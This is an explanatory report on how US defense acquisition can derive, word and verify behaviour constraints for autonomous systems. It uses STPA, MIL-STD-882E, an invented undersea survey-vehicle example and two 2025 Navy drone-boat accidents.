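# Developing, Tracing and Testing Behaviour Constraints in US Defense Acquisition of Autonomous Systems

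## Behaviour constraints and the acquisition problem they address

A behaviour constraint is a limit on what an autonomous system may do. It can forbid an uncrewed vehicle from entering a stretch of water, for instance, or require it to abandon its mission once its sensors degrade past a certain point. On a crewed ship, standing orders set such limits and the crew applies them with some judgement. An uncrewed vehicle has no crew, so somebody has to work out the limit beforehand, write it down, build it into the machine and show that it holds. In the United States, this work is part of defense acquisition, the process by which the Department of Defense (DoD, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) specifies, buys, tests and updates its equipment. Fasano and Silva (2026) argue in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval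 Postgraduate School thesis, that this process lacks a structured method for this work.

### What makes a system autonomous

Automation and autonomy differ, though people draw the line in different places. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reserves "automated" for systems that apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous sensor data. An autonomous system takes in data about an unstructured world, generates alternatives and decides between them under uncertainty. An underwater vehicle that runs between preset waypoints at a preset depth is automated. It would be autonomous if its software detected a gap in the sonar coverage, compared the energy needed for a second pass with the charge left in the battery, and selected a new route.

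Many real machines are hard to classify as either automatic or autonomous. According to War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, no clear boundary separates "automatic" from "automated" or "autonomous", and people may disagree about what to call a given system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes automatic systems without complex rules from its scope. For behaviour constraints, it is enough to ask whether the machine chooses among actions in situations that its designers did not list. If it does, someone needs to decide which choices are off limits.

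Autonomy also differs from artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Defense guidebook uses "autonomy" to mean that people have delegated a task to a machine that can carry it out without external control. AI is the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and is one way to do the delegated task. Machine learning is the part of AI in which machines learn from data without explicit programming. The guidebook illustrates the difference with a self-driving ground vehicle. A machine-learning component might interpret the camera images, a rule-based program might pick the route from road databases and live traffic reports, and a third component might combine the two outputs into braking, steering and signalling. The vehicle would count as autonomous even if none of the three used machine learning.

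Even a vehicle that runs entirely on hand-written rules can need behaviour constraints. Learned components add a difficulty because engineers cannot determine their behaviour by reading the code. The guidebook warns that it may be impossible to fully understand how such a "black box" maps inputs to outputs.

The level of human involvement also varies, even within one mission. With a human "in the loop", the system recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. A human "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a system with the human "out of the loop" acts without oversight. The ground vehicle might drive itself on a clear road, then pull over when it detects a construction crew and signal a remote operator to take it through. Remote operation is often impossible under water because acoustic links carry little data and drop out, and satellite signals do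 not reach a vehicle at depth. The operator may therefore be out of the loop even if nobody intended it.

Fasano and Silva, writing about such systems, define mission autonomy as the capability to plan, select and execute mission actions toward assigned objectives, "within defined constraints, and without continuous human control". Acquisition programs run into difficulty when they have to produce those constraints.

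### How DoD buys a system

A purchase begins with a need. Until recently, the armed services submitted their needs through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The Joint Force Requirements Process replaced it on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) *Policies and Guides Change Log*. According to a summary by AFACPO, a site that tracks changes in acquisition policy, the new process identifies and ranks the capabilities the joint force requires, with attention to shared operational problems and the combatant commands' needs. Needs at this level are broad, such as mapping the seabed in contested waters without risking a crew.

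A program office, the government team responsible for buying and managing the system, turns the need into requirements. A requirement states something the system must do or be, precisely enough for a contractor to design to it and a test organisation to check it. The approved set forms the requirements baseline, which the program office changes only through a controlled process. The contractor then designs and builds the system. Developmental testing accompanies the design work, and operational testing puts the system under realistic conditions. The service then fields the system and, if it includsoftware, keeps updating it.

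Testing includes verification and validation, which are easy to confuse. Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation shows that the system and the requirements themselves serve the real need. A vehicle could pass verification against a rule to keep clear of every cable on its chart and still fail validation because the chart omits a cable laid last year.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a system state or condition that can lead to an unacceptable loss, such as a heavy vehicle moving close above a fragile installation. Mission risk is broader and covers the chance and severity of any unacceptable outcome from carrying out the mission, including legal and strategic harm as well as physical damage. For example, a vehicle that strays into another state's waters may cause a crisis without damaging anything.

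According to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, DoD Directive 5000.01 and DoD Instruction 5000.02 set the general rules for defense acquisition. Since January 2020, the Adaptive Acquisition Framework has offered six pathways, which a program may combine. One pathway is for major weapons. Another, the middle tier, covers rapid prototyping and fielding and should take no more than five years. A third is for software and uses lighter requirements documents and repeated releases. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense told DoD's components to prefer the software pathway for all software development in weapon systems.

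These pathways reflect a long argument about when to settle requirements. In the linear development that GAO describes, a program fixes all its requirements at the start and measures its progress against a cost, schedule and performance baseline set equally early. In iterative development, the requirements evolve with what developers have demonstrated. DoD's November 2025 reforms strongly favor iterative development. One of the reform memoranda, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, calls speed of delivery "our organizing principle". But GAO found that most of the programs it reviewed do not fully follow the iterative practices of leading companies, and that the average time for a major program to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years.

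A behaviour constraint is hard to fit into either a linear or an iterative program. In a linear program, officials set it long before anyone has seen how the vehicle behaves. In an iterative program, the constraint may have to stay the same through successive releases while everything else changes, with less documentation to record it. The Department of Defense guidebook identifies a related weakness in the older pathways, which assume that a system does not change after deployment and needs no further testing.

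### Positive and negative requirements

Most requirements are positive, meaning that they state what the system shall do and how well, such as detecting an object with a given probability, classifying it with a given accuracy, or holding its position to a given precision. A tester can run the system, measure the result and compare it with the threshold.

Fasano and Silva contrast these with the negative requirement, which states what a system "shall not do under any conditions". A negative requirement is a behaviour constraint written as a formal requirement. Their examples cover restricted areas, sensitive infrastructure, degraded sensors and the authority to engage a target. The wordings below illustrate the same four kinds of limit and are not text from any DoD program.

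| Kind of limit | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Prohibited area | The vehicle shall not enter the marked zone without authorisation. |
| Prohibited action | The vehicle shall not touch or anchor on a seabed installation. |
| Abort condition | The vehicle shall not continue its survey after its sonar fails a self-test. |
| Limit of authority | The vehicle shall not engage a contact that an operator has not approved. |

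Two of these contain exceptions, as does one of Fasano and Silva's own examples, which bars entry to certain regions "without authorization". These exceptions seem to conflict with "under any conditions". The sensible reading is that the rule, including its exceptions, must hold in all circumstances, including in bad weather, after a software update and with a failing sensor. A more literal reading would ban the vehicle from such a region even when its commander had cleared it to enter.

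The words "shall not" also don't reliably distinguish a behaviour constraint from other requirements. "Shall abort the survey when the sonar fails" is worded as a positive requirement, but it sets the same limit as the third row of the table. Prohibitions differ from performance requirements mainly in the evidence they need. A demonstration can show that a vehicle reaches a performance threshold. Supporting a prohibition takes much more work because, as Fasano and Silva point out, engineers need evidence that something does not happen across a wide range of conditions.

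Prohibitions cannot replace positive requirements either. A vehicle that never leaves the pier would comply with all four rules in the table but fail to do any mapping. Fasano and Silva accept this and want prohibitions and positive requirements developed in parallel, with a separate software component to enforce the prohibitions.

Reconciling what a system must do with what it must not do is hard even for simple tasks. The Department of Defense guidebook describes systems engineers who want a robot arm to grasp a tool while avoiding the other objects in its workspace. They first write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, which is itself an object. They then list the objects the arm shall not touch, but the list inevitably misses something that later enters the workspace. Other teams remove the behavioural requirements as untestable and keep only a few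 that are too high-level for a designer to work out what the arm needs to do. The guidebook concludes that requirements for hardware, power and communications are tractable, but those for autonomous behaviour often are not.

### The claim about acquisition

Fasano and Silva argue that a trained model's behaviour depends on its data, training and surroundings, and can change with retraining. No set of positive requirements will therefore capture everything the system might do, and no test campaign will exercise every situation it might meet. The guidebook supports this from the tester's perspective. Requirements writers do not yet know the details of the scenarios the system will encounter, and "full prior knowledge is effectively impossible".

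The premise is sound, but the thesis is unclear about why. It describes AI behaviour as emergent, probabilistic and non-deterministic, with little distinction between the three. A trained model with fixed parameters can return the same output for the same input every time and still surprise its builders on an input they never tried. Conventional software of any size is also impossible to test exhaustively. The difficulty is mostly that tests can't cover every input, and learned components make it considerably worse because engineers have no readable rules for working out which untried inputs deserve attention.

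The thesis concludes from this premise that programs must make the limits explicit. Engineers who cannot predict everything a vehicle will do can still list what it must never do, and require every new version of the software to comply with that list. The argument is strongest where nobody can intervene, which is why Fasano and Silva concentrate on undersea vehicles. A program could leave some limits to an operator's judgement if one were watching the mission, but otherwise those limits must be decided before launch.

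The last step is the one open to dispute. In the abstract of their thesis, Fasano and Silva write that the processes by which DoD buys and checks its systems "do not yet provide structured methods" for writing behaviour constraints, keeping them current and showing that they hold. In the introduction, they make the milder claim that current processes provide "limited structured guidance". A single adequate method somewhere in DoD's library would refute the first claim, but the second could still hold if there were several partial ones. They note that safety analyses and policy documents already refer to prohibited behaviour and abort criteria, but find that these limits are not treated as requirements proper, which a program office holds in its baseline, traces to their reasons and verifies by test.

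According to the thesis, the gap leads program teams to rely on ad hoc decisions, verification to differ from one program to the next, and responsibility for what the vehicle does to become unclear. Operators then lose confidence and, in an extreme case, leaders cancel the program. These effects are plausible, but the thesis infers them from existing literature and does not measure them.

The claim that structured methods are lacking is best treated as a hypothesis to test against what DoD has published. The guidebook, which appeared nine months before the thesis, has sections on autonomy requirements, hazard analysis, runtime monitoring and structured safety arguments. It also states that it "is not a directive", so a program office may have a usable method but no obligation to use it. Whether that counts as a lack of structured methods depends on whether the complaint is about know-how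 or enforcement. It also depends on the stage of the work, since DoD could have good guidance for finding hazards and almost none for carrying the resulting constraint through a contract or a software update.

### An invented example: the survey vehicle and the cable

A single scenario shows how one constraint moves through all of those stages. The scenario is invented, as are its numbers, but it resembles the representative program in Fasano and Silva, a long-endurance undersea vehicle whose missions include seabed mapping.

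An uncrewed vehicle surveys an area of seabed. Its route-planning software, which includes a machine-learned component, updates the route as the survey proceeds. The vehicle must stay at least 500 m from a protected cable that crosses the seabed nearby.

The vehicle occasionally obtains a position fix, an outside measurement of its location. Between fixes, it estimates its position from its own motion. The error in that estimate never exceeds 0.5% of the distance travelled since the last fix, so 10 km after a fix the vehicle may be up to 50 m from its estimated position.

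The vehicle can go for long stretches without contact, and messages that get through may arrive late, so no operator can step in quickly if the vehicle heads toward the cable.

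## Deriving constraints from mission risk

The survey vehicle's 500 m limit still needs a justification. A program office would want to know what harm the limit prevents, why it is 500 m and not 100 m, and what else the vehicle must avoid. Engineers on DoD systems have two main ways to answer these questions. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start with the losses people want to avoid and work down to the commands that could cause them. Under MIL-STD-882E, DoD's system safety standard, they list hazards, rate the risk of each and reduce it until an official accepts what is left. STPA is better for deriving constraints, while the standard is better for making someone accountable for the remaining risk. A military vehicle also needs limits based on law or a commander's orders, which neither method will produce.

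### Losses, hazards and a first constraint

STPA assumes that accidents can happen even when no component fails. Older methods split a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that these methods treat failures as random events, which suits valves and wiring but not software or people. In one of their examples, the pilot of a Navy aircraft aimed at another Navy aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile as part of a planned test. The weapon software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Every component worked as its designers intended. A constraint against replacing a dummy missile with a live one would have covered the case.

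The analysis begins with losses. A loss can be anything that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a damaged reputation. For the survey vehicle, the list might be:

- L-1: damage to the cable
- L-2: loss of the vehicle
- L-3: failure to complete the survey
- L-4: a crisis with another state that takes the vehicle for a saboteur

The next step is to identify the hazards. In STPA, a system state is a hazard only if the designers can influence it and it will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, where the hazard is the release of radioactive material because engineers can control that, unlike the wind or the location of the nearest city. A hazard should not name a cause such as a failed sensor, because analysts may then overlook other causes. A suitable hazard for the vehicle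 is "H-1: The vehicle is less than 500 m from the protected cable [L-1, L-2, L-4]". The brackets list the losses it could cause.

The analysts invert the hazard to get a constraint: "SC-1: The vehicle must stay at least 500 m from the protected cable [H-1]". They can add another for when SC-1 has failed: "SC-2: If the vehicle comes closer than 500 m, it must detect this and avoid touching the cable [H-1]". They leave sonars, monitors and other devices out of both constraints because Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a solution this early can hide better ones. The analysts should also list the hazard that the vehicle does not complete its survey [L-3], since it could satisfy SC-1 without starting the survey.

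STPA does not supply the figure of 500 m. In some of their examples, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" in place of the number. For the cable, the distance would have to come from, for example, the vehicle's stopping distance, the accuracy of the chart, or a demand by the cable's owner. If a program records SC-1 without this reasoning, its staff will not be able to tell two years later whether 400 m would be enough.

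### From the constraint to individual commands

SC-1 is too broad for a software engineer to implement. The analysts therefore draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on and what information comes back. Each controller has a process model, the representation of the world it uses to choose commands. On the survey vehicle, mission staff ashore give objectives to the route-planning software, which commands the steering and propulsion. Position estimates and sonar data flow back up.

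Even this small diagram shows two problems. The mission staff get almost no feedback while the vehicle is submerged, so they cannot correct it. The route planner gets an estimated position, but perhaps no figure for its possible error. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the structure can make such flaws "painfully obvious" before the analysis itself begins.

The analysts then take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. The Department of Defense guidebook lists four possibilities: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, provides a sentence template that turns each type into a requirement on the controller. For the route planner, the results might look like this:

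| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not command a turn when the vehicle is heading into the 500 m zone. | The planner shall command a turn when the current course leads into the zone. |
| Given | The planner commands a survey leg that crosses the zone. | The planner shall not command a leg that enters the zone. |
| Wrong time | The planner commands the turn too late to complete it outside the zone. | The planner shall command the turn while the vehicle still has room to complete it. |
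| Wrong duration | The planner ends the turn while the vehicle is still heading for the zone. | The planner shall hold the turn until the course leads clear of the zone. |

Only one of the four constraints contains "shall not". If the program office had written only that prohibition, it would have missed the case in which the vehicle receives no bad command but continues straight toward the cable.

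The last step is to ask why each unsafe command might occur. Suppose that the vehicle has travelled 10 km since its last position fix and the route planner puts it 520 m from the cable. The position error may be as much as 50 m, so the true distance could be 470 m. The vehicle could therefore be in the zone even though the software has followed its rule and the navigation system is within its specification. To prevent this, the analysts can add a constraint that the estimated distance to the cable must be at least 500 m + 0.005*d*, where *d* is the distance travelled since the last fix. The minimum is then 550 m after 10 km and 700 m after 40 km.

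In other scenarios, the constraint belongs outside the route planner. If the chart shows the cable in the wrong place, no rule in the planner will help, so the constraint must apply to whoever loads the chart. If the planner commands a turn but a strong current carries the vehicle on, engineers need to limit the currents in which it may operate. False feedback can have the same effect as a bad decision. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced spurious signals as the legs unfolded. The software treated these signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 m above the surface. Engineers expected the signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

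Scenarios are also the part of an analysis most likely to have gaps. The four types of unsafe control action give analysts a checklist for each command, but the reasons a command might go wrong are open-ended. If a team overlooks navigation drift, for example, its table of constraints will look complete but lack the growing margin. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for this step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck, give scenarios a fixed structure like that of unsafe control actions, and let reviewers look for gaps.

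### The route through MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, approaches the same vehicle in terms of risk. It has a firmer status than the guidebook. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, cite DoD Instruction 5000.88 on engineering, under which a program's lead systems engineer will apply the standard's method to risks from system-related hazards.

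The edition in force is MIL-STD-882E, published in 2012, with Change 1, which DoD issued on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists it as active and most current, and a Department of the Air Force safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites MIL-STD-882E. According to Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023), Change 1 was meant to add considerations of civilian harm. The changes Hales lists do not alter the risk tables.

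A successor has been under discussion for years. Hales reports that a joint working group identified 31 outside standards as possible replacements, found only one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024) record in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the current standard by October 2024. The options were to revise it as MIL-STD-882F, cancel it in favour of an outside standard, or replace parts of it with references to such standards.

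Under the standard, the program manager and contractor first document their approach. They then identify hazards across hardware, software, human interfaces and the operating environment, and enter them in a tracking system. For each hazard, they choose a severity category and a probability level for the mishap that could follow. Severity depends on death, injury, environmental damage or money. A loss of $10 million or more is Catastrophic, as is a death, and a loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million is Critical. Probability runs from Frequent, for something likely to happen often in the life of an item, down to Improbable. The two ratings together give a risk level:

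| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose that a repair to the cable would cost $3 million, which makes the severity Critical. The probability is harder to assign because nobody has a history of failures for a new route planner, so the engineers must rely on the verbal definitions. If they judge contact with the cable "unlikely, but possible" in the vehicle's life, the level is Remote and the risk is Medium. If they judge it "likely to occur sometime", the level is Occasional and the risk is Serious. The people who will use the vehicle must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious risk, but not a Medium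 one.

According to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The standard instead uses the software's degree of control over the hardware, which it divides into five categories. Category 1, "Autonomous", covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention by anything else. In category 2, "Semi-Autonomous", an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. Category 3 has redundant safeguards, category 4 covers software that only informs an operator's decisions, and category 5 covers software that has no effect on safety.

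The control category and the severity together determine the software criticality index, which sets the level of rigor, the minimum analysis and testing the program must do. Because no operator can reach the survey vehicle in time, its route planner belongs in category 1 unless the program adds a separate safeguard. With Critical severity, the planner's index is 1, so the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. If engineers add an independent monitor that can turn the vehicle away, the planner moves to category 2, its index becomes 2, and code analysis is no longer mandatory. The monitor will also need its own rating. If the repair cost $12 million, the severity would be Catastrophic and the planner's index would be 1 with or without the monitor.

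Code analysis is hard to apply to the planner's machine-learned component, but the standard allows for incomplete work. If any of the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the program manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. A program that cannot meaningfully analyse a learned component may well have to record a High contribution for this reason.

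After rating the risks, the engineers choose ways to reduce them in a fixed order of preference. They should first try to eliminate the hazard, perhaps by moving the survey so far from the cable that no navigation error could bring the vehicle near it. If they cannot, they should change the design to make contact less likely or less damaging, for instance by using a lighter vehicle. The third choice is an engineered feature that interrupts the accident, such as the independent monitor. Warning devices come fourth, and do little for a vehicle whose operators cannot respond in time. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards.

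An enforced behaviour constraint on the vehicle is most naturally classed as an engineered feature, which is third in the order. A program that chooses one straight away may have missed a better option. It also cannot claim to have eliminated the hazard, because the standard uses "eliminated" only for a mishap that cannot occur, and software that keeps the vehicle away from the cable can fail.

After checking that the measures work, the program presents the remaining risk to the official with authority to accept it, before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. If the software or the mission changes and the risk turns out to be higher, an official has to accept it again.

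### Where the two results differ

The 500 m limit plays a different part in each analysis. In STPA, it follows directly from the hazard. Under MIL-STD-882E, the mishap is contact with the cable, and a vehicle that passes at 300 m has caused no loss that the severity table counts. The limit enters later, as one way to make contact less likely. The other results also diverge:

| Issue | STPA | MIL-STD-882E |
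|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | A causal scenario leads to a margin that grows with distance. | Engineers may record it as a causal factor. The basic process has no set step for turning it into a rule. |
| Crisis with another state | It is a loss if a stakeholder names it. | It has no place in the severity table unless it brings injury, damage or cost. |
| Size of the risk | No rating | Medium or Serious, depending on the estimate of probability |
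| Effort on the route planner | Not specified | Set by control category and severity |
| Decision on the remaining risk | Left to the program | An official must accept it |

MIL-STD-882E has an optional task called System Requirements Hazard Analysis, but a contract has to call for it by number. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the standard does little to define mitigation strategies matched to the level of risk. This is mostly fair, because the order of preference for mitigations is the same for Medium and High risks, apart from the advice about procedures, and the standard scales the work to the danger only for software.

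STPA's weaknesses are almost the reverse. The guidebook states that the method does not directly produce probability or severity, although a program can add a risk assessment to its results. A team with 80 constraints and money to enforce 30 could use STPA to rank them by the losses they trace to, but not to determine which scenarios are likely. The guidebook also warns of "a wide discrepancy in the quality of results", depending on the analysts' skill and on whether subject experts take part.

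However, a system with low average risk still needs constraints. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Koopman and Widen that managing risk only in total permits a "risk subsidy", in which good overall performance offsets unacceptable behaviour under particular conditions. For example, a vehicle might complete 99 surveys safely but cross the cable every time it meets a certain current. Its average risk would look acceptable, but SC-1 would still rule out the behaviour.

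It is sensible to use both methods, with STPA to find the constraints and the standard to rate them, set the level of effort and get sign-off on the remaining risk. At least for deriving constraints, DoD has a mandatory risk process and a published description of a structured method that fits inside it, which counts against the broad form of Fasano and Silva's claim.

### Evidence that STPA finds more

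Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older techniques, such as fault tree analysis, their method, STPA, found all the causal scenarios that the older technique found and many more, at much lower cost. The additional scenarios often involved software or cases in which nothing failed. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts weren't told about, and only STPA found the cause. Blind tests like these are good evidence in principle, but Leveson and Thomas teach the method, and the handbook passage that reports the comparisons gives no counts or study designs, only references to workshop presentations.

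The guidebook describes one military case in more detail, a 2023 study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes when a team of experts applied STPA shortly before flight testing. They found that the network's inputs on several control axes could lead to hazardous situations, that the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its safe flight limits was inadequate, and that some procedures for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous. The manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe was possibly unsafe. In all, the team found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

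STPA found 50 issues in an aircraft that already had a full set of approvals, which suggests that the mandatory processes miss a good deal that STPA can find. But this was not a controlled comparison, and a second group of experts using a different method, or no particular method, might also have found problems that the first reviews missed. The figures also do not show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident. To separate the effect of STPA from the effect of a second review, researchers would need to give the same aircraft to matched teams using different methods.

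### What the mission contributes

Both analyses assume that much is already known about what the vehicle is doing and what its commanders could not tolerate. Mission engineering, which analyzes a whole military task rather than one machine, can supply some of this information. Its central product is the mission thread, the sequence of steps and events that must occur for the mission to succeed. *Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements* (Fazzini and Herber, 2026) illustrates the mission thread with an aircraft that photographs the edge of a wildfire. The aircraft must fly around heavy smoke, approach without interfering with firefighting aircraft, take the images, have contingencies for unsafe winds, and keep enough fuel to get home. Several of these steps contain limits that an order simply to photograph the fire would leave out.

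The survey vehicle's mission thread affects how much area a constraint prevents it from surveying. If the survey leg nearest the cable comes last, 40 km after the previous position fix, the vehicle must stay an estimated 700 m from the cable. If mission staff put that leg directly after a fix and keep it to 4 km, the position error will not exceed 20 m and an estimated 520 m is enough. The same vehicle, under the same rule, can then survey a strip 180 m wide that was previously out of reach.

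Fazzini and Herber also ask programs to write a statement of success before they have any figures. In their example, an aircraft supporting ground troops succeeds if it arrives in time, has the intended effect and "does not create unacceptable civilian or ground troop risk". A supporting definition is that "mission abort remains available throughout the duration of the attack window". Both limit behaviour from the start of design, alongside the mission's purpose, but they are too vague to build from because nobody has yet defined "unacceptable". Fazzini and Herber developed their approach because DoD's Mission Engineering Guide lacks a process for defining requirements and assumes that the customer's needs are already clear.

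In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) show how such statements can feed into STPA. They brought together two commanders, two designers and an analyst to discuss a small reconnaissance drone. The commanders defined success as a clear, continuous video feed of the area, whatever it showed, and failure as missing a real threat. They also named outcomes they would not accept, including the loss of classified equipment and collateral damage from a crash. The analysts treated these as losses and worked down from them to individual commands, using a version of STPA adapted for security.

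In a separate example about an armed drone, Carter and colleagues derive the constraint that nobody shall issue a command to fire while friendly forces are in the target area. They trace how an operator could break it in good faith if an attack on the sensor feed hid those forces. The exercise is small and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the constraints were better than what an analyst would have written alone. But the commanders knew things no analyst could have worked out from the drone's design, such as which failures they could accept.

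### Limits that come from law and command

Some constraints govern the harm a system is meant to cause rather than accidents. Braun and colleagues divide the risks of defense systems into unintended harm by the system, intended harm by the system, and harm from the threat it counters. When an air-defense missile destroys an attacking aircraft, debris falling on a house is unintended harm, which safety engineering can try to reduce. Destroying the aircraft is the weapon's purpose, and Braun and colleagues point out that a safety process that also reduced this intended harm would leave the system with no function. They assign intended harm to military decisions and to requirements that comply with the law governing the conduct of war.

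MIL-STD-882E covers mishaps, which Braun and colleagues take to mean harm that the designers and operators did not intend. An armed vehicle that selects a contact, fires and hits it has had no mishap by that definition, but it may still have attacked something the law protects or acted without the approval its orders required. The limits that forbid such acts come from legal review, in which lawyers examine a weapon or operation against the law of war, and from rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and how they may use force. The survey vehicle is unarmed, but it too could break the law or its orders by entering another state's waters without permission.

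STPA can handle such a limit once somebody has set it. The analysts enter "use of force without authority" as a loss and work down to the commands as usual, but they cannot decide who may give the authority or which waters are closed. Rules of engagement also change from one operation to the next, so a constraint that fixes them in the software will go out of date. The program needs a constraint whose details, such as a list of closed areas, the commander can set before launch.

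Change 1 brings part of this into the safety standard. Hales shows that the change adds civilian-harm requirements to the examples of requirements that a program must identify, put in its specifications and pass down to subcontractors. The DoD action plan behind the change gives a planned way to abort after launch as one example of a feature for future weapons. The change defines civilian harm as the result of military operations "during the conduct of hostilities", so a peacetime survey that cut a civilian communications cable would fall outside the definition, even though the cable could count as infrastructure on which civilian life depends.

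### Ready-made lists

A program can start from existing lists of risks and design rules. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, has compiled 565 risk elements for autonomous systems, grouped in 13 dimensions. The Department of Defense also has a safety guide for unmanned systems, which includes general design rules known as precepts. The guide is meant to support safety reviews by the armed services and the design of safe vehicles and their safety-related software. It is written for program managers, designers and test managers as well as safety engineers.

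STPA's results depend on the analyst, and such lists help most by catching what the analyst missed. Once a team has finished its scenarios, it can check whether the analysis covers each entry on the list, and may find that it overlooked navigation drift or an out-of-date chart. A list is a poor starting point, though. It cannot include details specific to one cable in one survey area, and a team that works through 565 entries may mistake finishing the list for understanding the vehicle. A constraint copied from a list also has no link to a loss, so nobody can tell later whether the program still needs it.

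### Two drone-boat accidents in 2025

Two accidents during US Navy tests in California show what these methods could have contributed. DefenseScoop reported that on 23 June 2025 an unmanned vessel under tow overturned a support boat in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. The Navy stopped the test early and asked the Coast Guard and local harbor patrols to help rescue the captain, who had gone into the water. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, the towed vessel had reportedly received an inadvertent command.

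In STPA terms, this was a command given when it should not have been. The corresponding constraint is that the vessel shall not apply propulsion while under tow. A control structure might have revealed the need for this constraint, because during a tow two controllers act on one hull, the captain of the towing boat and whoever can send commands to the unmanned vessel. Leveson and Thomas list this flaw, in which controllers issue conflicting commands that none of them can detect or resolve. Under MIL-STD-882E, the severity is Catastrophic because somebody could have drowned, so a procedure telling operators to send no commands during a tow should not be the only protection. Physically disconnecting the propulsion before the tow would be much better. The accident has little to do with machine decision-making, so a program that looked for constraints only in the autonomy software could have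 missed this one.

The other accident happened in July. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled unexpectedly and that, while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another ran into its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the stalled boat lying immobile and adrift while the other approached at high speed.

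The moving boat needs a constraint to keep a set distance from every other vessel, including stationary ones. The stalled boat needs one to alert nearby vessels when it loses propulsion. The people running the test also need one, which could be to stop all traffic near a drifting boat. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Each company could have analysed its own product thoroughly and still missed a hazard that arose between them, so the Navy, as the only party with authority over both boats, had to own the constraint addressing that hazard. An investigator would also want to know whether the moving boat had a rule about stationary vessels, because a missing rule would point to the hazard analysis, while a failed one would point to the boat's sensors, enforcement software or testing.

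## Writing a constraint that can be tested

The hazard analysis produced SC-1, which requires the survey vehicle to stay at least 500 m from the protected cable. A contractor could build to SC-1 and still end up in a dispute with the test team, because it doesn't specify whose position estimate counts, how long the limit applies or which chart shows the cable. If the program office had used the more usual wording, "shall not enter", many requirements engineers would have objected to that phrase before raising any of these omissions.

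### The objection to "shall not"

The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), includes a rule against the word "not", because "not" implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time. A vehicle that stays out of the zone on 1,000 surveys could enter it on the next. The list of things a system should not do also has no natural end, so INCOSE recommends rewriting each prohibition as a statement of what the system does. The summary sheet, *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), has a further rule against absolutes such as "always" and "never".

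These rules govern wording and proof, and they still allow requirements to include limits. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard on requirements engineering, defines a requirement as a statement of a need together with its constraints and conditions. It defines a condition as a measurable attribute that indicates when the requirement applies. For example, "shall not enter the zone" states a constraint but no condition.

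Some of INCOSE's rewrites change what the requirement permits. "Shall not fail" becomes an availability of at least 95%, and "shall not contain mercury" becomes an exposure limit of 0.025 mg per cubic metre over eight hours. The mercury rewrite is sensible, since no instrument can measure down to zero and the concern is poisoning. A percentage would be a bad way to rewrite a keep-out zone, because a vehicle required to stay clear of the cable for 95% of a 100-hour survey could spend five hours directly above it.

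Removing the word "not" also does little to make a constraint easier to test. "The vehicle shall not come within 500 m of the cable" and "the vehicle shall stay at least 500 m from the cable" rule out almost exactly the same positions. Neither can be fully confirmed, because both leave the time span and circumstances unlimited.

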